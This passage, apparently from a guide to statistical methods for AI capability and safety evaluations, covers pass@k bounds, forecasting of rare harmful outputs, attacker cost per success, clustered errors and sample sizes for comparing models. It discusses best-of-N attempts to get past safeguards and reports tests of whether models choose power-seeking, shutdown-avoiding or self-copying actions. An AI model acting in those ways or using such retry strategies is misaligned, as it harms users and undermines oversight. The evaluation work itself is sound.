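|---|---|---|---|
| All 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Half below about 5%, some much higher | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| Half below about 0.1%, a few very high | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| A tenth always fall, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

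Evaluators who make one attempt at each target can't tell these cases apart. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives limits that hold however the rates vary. If all n attempts fail on a share q of targets, the share that would withstand k attempts is between q^(k/n) and q. For example, if evaluators make one attempt per target and 10% succeed, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is between 10% and 65%. The simple formula gives the top of this range, so it is cautious when evaluators want to rule a capability out but may exaggerate the risk when they want to rule it in.

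However, the formula is correct for an actor who moves to a new, randomly chosen target after each failure, even though the targets differ. If a tenth of networks always fall and the rest never do, attacking ten random networks once each has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). The estimand therefore has to specify whether the actor wants one particular target or any target.

The formula also assumes that the actor learns nothing from a failure. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes attempts that build on earlier ones, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. An actor who learns this way may do better than the formula predicts.

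### Estimating pass@k

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. Evaluators could estimate it by putting the observed success rate into the formula, but the result would be too low on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe the standard unbiased estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. For c successes in n attempts, it is:

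1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the estimator gives the share of groups of k that contain at least one success. GPT-5.5's ten attempts form 252 groups of five, and 21 of these contain no success, so its estimated pass@5 is 92%. Treating the observed success rate of 30% as the true rate would give 83%.

If no attempt succeeds, the estimated pass@k is zero for every k, so evaluators who want to rule out a capability still need the zero-success bound. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the network, so its estimated pass@5 is 0%, but the upper bound is 78%.

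Evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because applying the formula to the average success rate estimates a different quantity. The choice of k can also change a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a Qwen model on about 500 business tasks. Further training raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. With five tries the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared, so a persistent user would have gained little from the training. It seems to have made the model more reliable mainly on tasks it could already solve.

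### Predicting beyond the tested number of tries

The unbiased estimator works only if k is no larger than n. To predict pass@k for larger k, researchers need a model of how success rates vary between tasks. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the error rate above.) *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used it early on to describe pass@k. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the beta distribution implies that the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). The hardest tasks determine α, so a low α means that progress slows early.

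Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta-binomial model, which extends the beta distribution to account for the randomness of a limited number of attempts. They choose the two parameters that make the observed success counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted beta distribution. They also give more attempts to tasks with few successes, since easy tasks are little help in predicting results at large k. On programming problems, maths problems and AdvBench prompts, their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of older methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

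Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a similar model for attempts to get past safeguards. They used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. When they instead put each request's observed rate into the simple formula, the average error was 12 points, and the predictions were almost always too low. This approach treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed. They also found that one attack method was less successful than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

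These predictions depend on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per task generally can't determine pass@k for k larger than n, however many tasks evaluators add. More tasks give a more precise estimate of the distribution of success counts, but different sets of underlying success rates can produce the same distribution. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, they tested how closely they could estimate the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail from only 16 attempts per problem. The possible values differed by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another.

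The larger factor can matter less for a safety decision. If the chance that every try fails is between 0.001% and 2.6%, the actor will almost certainly succeed. If it is between 50% and 75%, the factor is only 1.5, but the chance of success could be anything from 25% to 50%. Evaluators should therefore state in the plan how far its conclusion relies on extrapolation, and report the range of possible values alongside the prediction.

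### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A deployed chatbot receives many different queries, and a few may be far more likely than the rest to produce a harmful answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that events too rare to observe in testing can become fairly common at the scale of deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such events from a much smaller set of queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

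The method starts with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour. Two queries may both get a safe answer when evaluators try them once, even if one gets a harmful answer 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in a billion. Evaluators can estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is outputting a specific sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

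Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n:

−ln(−ln p(n)) = a + b × ln(n)

The method estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest-risk queries in the test, then extends the line. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

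The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each. The team used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast three quantities, and compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. The errors below are geometric averages of the factor by which a forecast was off.

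| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000–90,000 queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The extreme-value method forecast the highest elicitation probability to within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when it used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test.

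Many of the probabilities behind the 50-fold error were tiny because the team was measuring the chance of one exact sentence. If the true chance is one in a trillion, a 50-fold error makes no practical difference. In a more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The typical error was about 1.5-fold, and 75% of forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the term more than half the time. This experiment was smaller, with 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the key term without giving usable instructions.

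Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. The actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points. A developer would most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, but in those cases the error was 14 points, only slightly better than the log-normal method's 18.

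The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. It also provides no confidence interval, so developers can use a forecast as a warning that failures may appear later even if testing found none, but not to rule out a risk at a stated confidence. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since applied the method outside language models by training agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

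### The cost of one success

For actors who can keep trying, money may be the main limit. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular is a security company that sells AI evaluations, so it may benefit if developers adopt more detailed measures, but the calculation is easy to check.

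In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run. Even at this low success rate, the expected cost per success was $224, which many criminals could afford. Because $224 is an average, an actor who spent that much would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance would take about 175 runs and $670.

The estimate can be very uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but if the result were one success in 60, the 95% interval for the expected cost would run from about $43 to $9,000. If the model never succeeds, evaluators can divide the cost of one attempt by the zero-success bound to get a lower limit on the expected cost. Ten failures at $85 each show only that a success would cost at least $330 on average.

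Prices also fall, and an attacker may have cheaper or better software than the evaluators. Irregular recommends reporting both the price and the amount of text the model used, and leaving a margin for such differences.

### Who can retry, and who can recognise a success

Irregular argues that cost matters most for attackers who target many systems, face few consequences for failure and need only an occasional success. An intelligence agency attacking one well-defended system may have plenty of money but only a few attempts, because a failure may alert the defenders, who can then close the route or strengthen the whole system.

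To see how much detection matters, suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, the actor has up to 100 tries, and each failure has some chance of ending the campaign.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a 10% chance of being stopped after each failure reduces the overall risk by a factor of about seven. The benefit is smaller if the actor can return under another account or move to another target. Evaluators shouldn't assume that detection works unless someone has tested it.

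The actor also has to recognise a success. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) says that researchers designed pass@k for code generation, where they can run each program and check whether it passes the tests. Someone attacking a network can see whether a protected file has opened. A novice who asks for laboratory instructions may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being correct, ten answers will include a correct one 65% of the time, but a novice who picks one at random will be right only 10% of the time. Trying all ten in a laboratory would take far more time and money than generating them.

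### Setting k and the budget before testing

The number of tries has to come from the threat model, a description of who might misuse the system and how. If evaluators choose it after a test with no successes, they can make the same result look reassuring or alarming. After 299 failed attempts and no successes, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 9.5% for ten tries and 63% for 100.

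Before testing, evaluators should therefore write down:

- The actor's budget and the cost of each try, including any work outside the model.
- Whether the actor wants one particular target or any target.
- How the actor recognises a success.
- How likely a failure is to end the campaign, and the evidence for that figure.
- The resulting number of tries, k, and the highest acceptable risk over all of them.

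Suppose a criminal group has $1,000 and each run costs $3.81, as in Irregular's test. The group can afford 262 tries. To show with 95% confidence that the group's chance of succeeding at least once is below 5%, evaluators would need about 15,300 runs without a success, which would cost about $58,000.

If the evaluators and the actor pay the same prices, the evaluators always have to spend about 58 times the actor's budget to meet this standard. Ruling out success by a group with $1 million to this standard would cost about $58 million. If the evaluators accept a 50% risk, they still have to spend more than four times the actor's budget. The plan should specify in advance which safeguards the developer will apply if nobody is willing to pay for the test.

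## Maths templates and code repositories: counting related trials correctly

Most of the bounds so far assume that attempts are independent. Suppose evaluators make five attempts at each of 20 tasks and want a conclusion about all tasks of that kind. They have 100 results, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, because the task may be too hard for it. If all five attempts at a task always ended the same way, the 100 results would contain no more information than 20. The same problem arises between tasks when several come from the same template or code repository.

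### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results in a cluster are. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters, and also the correlation between two results from the same cluster. Let V be the variance of a single result. The total of the m results in a cluster then has a variance made up of V for each result and ρV for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

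mV + m(m − 1)ρV = mV × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent results would give mV. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It stays the same when evaluators average over many clusters of equal size, and intervals widen by a factor of its square root. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the idea comes from survey research.

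With five attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 100 attempts have an effective sample size of about 33. If every attempt fails, the upper bound on the success rate is about 9%, compared with 3% for 100 independent attempts.

The 9% is an approximation because, as Kaur points out, the design effect is a formula for variance. The chance that every attempt fails depends on how success rates are spread across tasks, and different spreads can have the same ρ. The bound is about 5% if attempts always succeed on a few tasks and rarely succeed on the rest, and nearly 8% if they succeed about half the time on a few tasks and never on the rest. The beta-binomial model gives 6.4%.

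The table shows what 100 failures establish under different layouts when ρ is 0.5.

| Layout | Effective trials | Bound from effective trials | Beta-binomial bound | Bound counting each task once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 tasks, 2 attempts each | 67 | 4.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 20 tasks, 5 attempts each | 33 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 13.9% |
| 10 tasks, 10 attempts each | 18 | 15.2% | 10.0% | 25.9% |

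The last column holds for any ρ, as long as the tasks are independent draws from the population. A model can't fail all five attempts at a task more often than it fails the first, so evaluators can safely count the five as one. They may have to do this when every attempt fails, because results that don't vary provide no estimate of ρ. The other two bounds need a value of ρ from earlier tests.

### Correlations in published tests

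In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The median ρ implies that intervals should be 1.99 times as wide as they would be if the runs were independent, and resampling the data gave a factor of 2.05. With correct intervals, the data could not separate the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard.

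These figures apply to conclusions about new problems. For conclusions about the 99 problems alone, the naive interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it treated fixed differences in difficulty between problems as noise. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that keeps outputs fairly uniform. Models that vary more from run to run would probably have a lower ρ.

Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation sway its next one. The study had 8,387 observations but only 63 test items, about 133 per item. Although ρ was only 0.066, Temkit put the effective sample size at about 870. For content moderation, an ordinary test found a clear effect, but the interval from resampling whole items barely included zero.

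Which clusters matter depends on the estimand. Temkit's observations also came from 12 models, with about 700 observations per model and a ρ of 0.026. If those models were treated as a sample of language models in general, the design effect from this grouping alone would be about 19, twice the design effect for items.

Clustering can also help when every model answers the same prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention, 2,400 answers to 120 prompts carried only as much information as 407 independent answers for comparing types of prompt. But differences in prompt difficulty largely cancelled out in comparisons between models, because every model answered the same prompts, so it would have been a mistake to apply the design effect to those comparisons.

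### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks with related questions, such as several about one passage. To calculate one, evaluators subtract the overall mean from each result and add up the differences within each cluster of related questions. They then square these totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of results. A cluster's squared total is larger when its differences point the same way, because unrelated differences tend to cancel.

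Suppose a model answers ten problems from each of ten templates, and gets every problem right for five templates and wrong for the other five. Its score is 50%, and the ordinary standard error is 5 percentage points. Within each template, the differences between the problem scores (1 or 0) and the mean of 0.5 add up to +5 or −5. The clustered standard error is therefore √(10 × 25)/100 = 0.158, or 15.8 percentage points, the same as for ten independent results with a 50% score.

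Accounting for related trials can greatly widen the intervals on a safety test. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break EU law when they carry out ordinary requests. It expanded 60 hand-written requests to 600 and ran each ten times. For six of the seven models, the clustered intervals were 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the standard ones. For the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two published intervals are identical, which may be an error.

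The cluster bootstrap computes a 95% confidence interval by resampling whole clusters. A program draws clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the score. It repeats both steps thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. METR's method for time horizons also resamples within each cluster, which makes it a hierarchical bootstrap.

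Both methods estimate how much clusters differ using only the clusters in the test. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that the resulting intervals may cover the truth far less often than they should. With clusters of equal size, the bootstrap understates the variance by 10% on average when there are ten clusters and by half when there are two. With only one cluster, every resample is the same and the interval has zero width. The usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors is also too small, because the standard error is a rough estimate. The standard correction raises the multiplier to 2.26 for ten clusters and 12.7 for two.

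In simulations by Anglin with about 30 texts per person, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, an interval based on the effective sample size contained it 93.0% of the time, and a further correction for the number of people raised this to 94.7%.

When a test has no successes, all the results are the same, so clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both give an interval of zero width. Neither can be used to rule out a capability in this case.

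### Qiu's test of advance planning

Evaluators could avoid relying on a few clusters if they knew ρ before the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked whether earlier data can predict how much precision is lost when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources.

The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, has 250 templates based on 100 school maths questions, and each template produces many variants. A small maths model answered 20 variants per template. For each layout below, Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems and compared each set's score with the score on the whole pool.

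| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of naive 95% intervals | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The naive intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, they missed the true score about half the time.

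To predict this loss, Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original questions and checked the prediction on the other 85. The estimate was 0.74, which gave a design effect implying that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with 100. The measured ratio was 3.52. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but each 100-template set used a large share of those available. The sets therefore overlapped heavily, and their scores varied less than the formula predicts.

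Survey statisticians correct for this with extra factors. If evaluators draw t of T sources and v of the N problems in each, the variance of the score is:

(1 − t/T) × B/t + (1 − v/N) × W/(tv) + A/(tv)

B is the variance between sources, W is the variance between problems from one source, and A is the variance from repeated attempts. The first term disappears when evaluators use every source. With these factors and the actual mix of difficulty levels, the predicted ratio was 3.49, almost exactly right. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. The factors apply only to conclusions about the existing pool, so evaluators who want to cover templates that nobody has written should leave them out.

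The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Developers have published task-by-task results for many systems, so the planning data were free. Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to predict how precisely 40 tasks would measure the other 119. The prediction was that drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories would give a standard deviation 27% higher than drawing 40 tasks at random. For the typical submission it was 25% higher, which made those 40 tasks about as precise as 26 random ones. Three earlier submissions predicted this loss of precision nearly as well as the ten did.

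Repositories mattered much less than templates, with a ρ of about 0.04. This ρ varied between submissions, so the prediction suits a typical system better than any particular one. Choosing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points because it gave small repositories too much weight.

After a test, Qiu widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using ρ from the earlier data. For single-attempt success, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated layouts of both benchmarks.

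The widened intervals failed for pass@16, covering the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Estimates of ρ for pass@16 ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. This is a serious problem for evaluators worried about persistent attackers.

Predictions for a single repository were also poor. The predicted rise in standard deviation was 24% and the measured rise was 16%. Predictions from different sets of ten submissions ranged from slightly too low to about 40% too high. Only three repositories had the 40 tasks needed, and one of those had 44. The widened interval still worked because the predicted rise was too high, which made the interval wider than necessary, but the cluster bootstrap interval never covered the true value.

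Qiu also found two problems in choosing the clusters. Templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original questions, and an early version of the study used those questions in both the pilot and the check, which made the pass@16 results look slightly better than they were. On MATH-500, a third benchmark, the design effect fitted well with problems grouped by subject and difficulty only because the mix of subjects and difficulties changed from draw to draw. Keeping the mix fixed removed this problem.

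The GSM-Symbolic results come from one model, and Qiu doesn't show that the ρ estimated from it would apply to another. Estimating ρ from earlier systems is even harder for a new dangerous capability, because those systems may all have failed every task, in which case their results provide no estimate.

### More tasks or more attempts

Suppose building a task costs c_t and running one attempt costs c_a. With k attempts at each of n tasks, the total cost is n(c_t + k × c_a). Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the most precise estimate for similar tasks comes from:

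k = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c_t/c_a)]

| Cost of a task, relative to one attempt | Best k if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 32 | 18 |

If suitable tasks already exist, evaluators should attempt each one once before repeating any. For the median model in the study by Zhou and colleagues, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at most 14%. Evaluators should also spread the tasks over as many sources as possible. With Qiu's ρ of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

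The exact number of repeats matters less than avoiding a poor split between questions and repeats. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then, when those ran out, new prompt wordings. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cheng, Du and colleagues divided 1,100 outputs per model setup between new programming tasks and repeats. Their intervals were a median of 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling, which would normally need about twice as many outputs to match them.

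More attempts per task are worthwhile when tasks are expensive, when the conclusion concerns only the tested tasks, or when evaluators need to estimate pass@k. A pilot also needs two or three attempts per task to separate differences between tasks from differences between runs. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, so it is worth attacking many times. But if the conclusion is about company networks in general, those attempts form a single cluster, and the next part of the budget should go towards a second network.

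## Comparing two models on a benchmark: sample size by power or by precision

Evaluators can use the design effect to calculate how much information a set of trials contains, but not how much they need. In a test against a fixed threshold, the threshold rate largely determines the number of attempts. But many evaluations compare two models, such as a new model and its predecessor, or one model with and without safeguards. Evaluators can justify the sample size for these comparisons by power, starting from a difference worth detecting, or by precision, starting from an interval narrow enough to base a decision on.

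### The two calculations

Suppose evaluators want an 80% chance of telling a model with a 50% success rate from one with a 60% rate, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each model makes one attempt at each of n independent tasks, they need approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 replaces the earlier 1.645 because this test is two-sided. The formula gives about 385 tasks per model. More exact versions give slightly higher numbers, so it is reasonable to plan for 390.

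For a precision calculation, evaluators choose the half-width d of the interval around one success rate p:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the rate is near 50%, estimating it to within ±10 points takes 96 tasks, and estimating it to within ±5 points takes 385. The similarity between 385 and 390 is a coincidence. With 385 tasks, evaluators can estimate one model's rate to within 5 points, but with 390 tasks per model they can estimate the difference between two models only to within 7 points.

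| Tasks per model | Half-width for one rate | Half-width for the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 10 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| 390 | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 5 points |

At 95% confidence and 80% power, the detectable difference is 1.43 times the half-width of the confidence interval for the difference, because (1.96 + 0.84)/1.96 = 1.43. Every sample size therefore implies both a precision and a detectable difference, and the two justifications differ in which one evaluators choose first.

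The interval for the difference between two models' scores can exclude zero even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead them. If two models score 50% and 58% on 390 tasks each, their intervals overlap, running from 45% to 55% and from 53% to 63%, but the interval for the difference is 8 ± 7 points, which excludes zero.

### Asking both models the same questions

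In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, still the usual reference, Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions with these results:

| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
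|---|---|---|
| **Newer model right** | 88 | 28 |
| **Newer model wrong** | 12 | 72 |

The newer model scores 58% and the older one 50%. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a difference of 8 ± 9.7 points, which could easily be chance. The paired analysis uses the 40 questions on which the models disagree (20% of the total). Its standard error is √[(0.20 − 0.08²)/200], or 3.1 points, so the difference is 8 ± 6.1 points and the interval excludes zero. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, the 40 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12 only 1.7% of the time.

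To plan a paired test, evaluators need to guess how often the models will disagree. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a slightly cautious formula for the difference that m questions can detect with 80% power when the models disagree on a share s of them:

δ ≈ 2.8 × √(s/m)

If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a comparison on 100 questions can detect a difference of 8.9 points, and one on 500 can detect a difference of 4.0. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 160 questions if the models disagree on 20% of them. If their answers are unrelated, models with rates of 50% and 60% disagree on half the questions, and the number needed is again about 390.

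Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with compressed versions of themselves on four benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. The largest difference was 3.2 points. A difference that size would be detectable if the disagreement rate were 5%, but not if it were 10%. They couldn't tell which rate was right because they hadn't kept the result for each question. A plan should therefore require evaluators to save every result. It should also specify the exact wording of the prompt, because changes in wording alone shifted scores on one benchmark by 2 to 10 points.

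### How repeated attempts cut the variance

Miller's formula for the number of questions covers both pairing and repeated attempts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference worth detecting. ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the models' true success rates, and shrinks as the models become more alike. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer to a given question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Evaluators can estimate the variances from earlier results. If questions come in related groups, evaluators need the clustered versions of these quantities.

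In the paper's main example, each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, and the answers have no randomness. Miller puts ω² at 1/9, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. However, these assumptions give an ω² of 1/12 and about 727 questions. An ω² of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third.

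The error doesn't affect the formula, but it does affect an example with a 198-question benchmark and answers that vary. According to the paper, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still repeats the uncorrected figures.

The next table shows how many questions evaluators need to detect a 5-point difference, assuming that success rates have the same spread and that answers vary.

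| Correlation between the models' success rates | 1 answer per question | 4 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pairing has no benefit) | 1,570 | 785 | 628 |
| 0.5 | 1,309 | 524 | 367 |
| 0.9 | 1,099 | 314 | 157 |

If each model answers each question once, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by less than a third, even when the models are very similar, because most of the remaining noise comes from random variation in the answers. Pairing combined with ten answers per question reduces the number of questions by 90%, to 157. It doesn't reduce the number of attempts, since ten answers to each of 157 questions make 1,570 attempts per model.

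Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in real data from many benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, the observed scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging each model's answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. A true difference equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time, so 80% power requires a true difference 1.43 times as large.

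This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repeated runs barely narrow the interval for one model's score. Differences in difficulty between questions account for most of that interval's width, but they largely cancel out in a paired comparison. Repeated runs reduce the noise in the answers that remains.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, just to make the answers less random. Doing so can change the estimand, so evaluators should do it only if they want to study the model at the lower setting. For example, if a model's chances of getting true/false questions right range evenly from 33% to 100%, its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more probable answer, and its average score rises to 75%.

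### Why normal intervals fail on small tests

All these formulas depend on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large enough sample approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that evaluators shouldn't rely on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Such tests are common because good questions are expensive. For example, labeling one benchmark of 510 legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

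They tested the intervals on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

The shortfall is much worse in smaller tests. Under the same assumptions, the exact coverage for ten questions is 77%. In 18% of such tests, the model gets every question right or every question wrong, so the normal interval has zero width. Low success rates cause the same problem in larger tests. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a nominal 95% interval from 100 attempts contains the true rate only 87% of the time, because 13% of tests have no successes.

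For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every success rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] of p. It still uses a normal approximation, but with a standard error calculated from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. The Bayesian interval comes from assuming that all success rates are equally likely, then updating on the results. This table compares both with the exact interval used earlier for the network attacks.

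| Method | 0 successes in 20 | 1 success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −5% to 15% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide. That criticism is fair when evaluators want to describe a model's performance, but ruling out a dangerous capability requires a guaranteed error rate. A one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound falls below 10% after 25 straight failures, even though a model with a 10% success rate has a 7% chance of failing all 25 attempts. The exact bound falls below 10% only after 29 straight failures, which the same model has less than a 5% chance of producing.

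Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for the difference between two models' scores, preferably paired ones. The same analysis gives the probability that one model is better. If two models score 60% and 50% on separate sets of 100 questions, the first is better with a probability of about 92%, even though the interval for the difference includes zero. This probability depends on what is assumed about the models' true success rates before seeing the data. They found that Bayesian intervals were too wide when the true rates were less spread out than assumed, though this problem shrank fairly quickly with more data.

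Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller recommends normal intervals for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that these intervals work with thousands of questions, though they say there is no sharp cutoff. Evaluators planning a small comparison can use the normal formula for a first estimate of the sample size, then simulate the test with the interval they intend to report.

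*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table with one row per model and question. It calculates Wilson and exact intervals, runs paired tests, and estimates how many questions evaluators need to detect a given difference, either by formula or by simulation. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas compared nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points were significant at the 5% level before a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, but not after it. Only total scores were public, so the tests were unpaired, and a paired analysis might separate more of the models.

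### Which basis fits which claim

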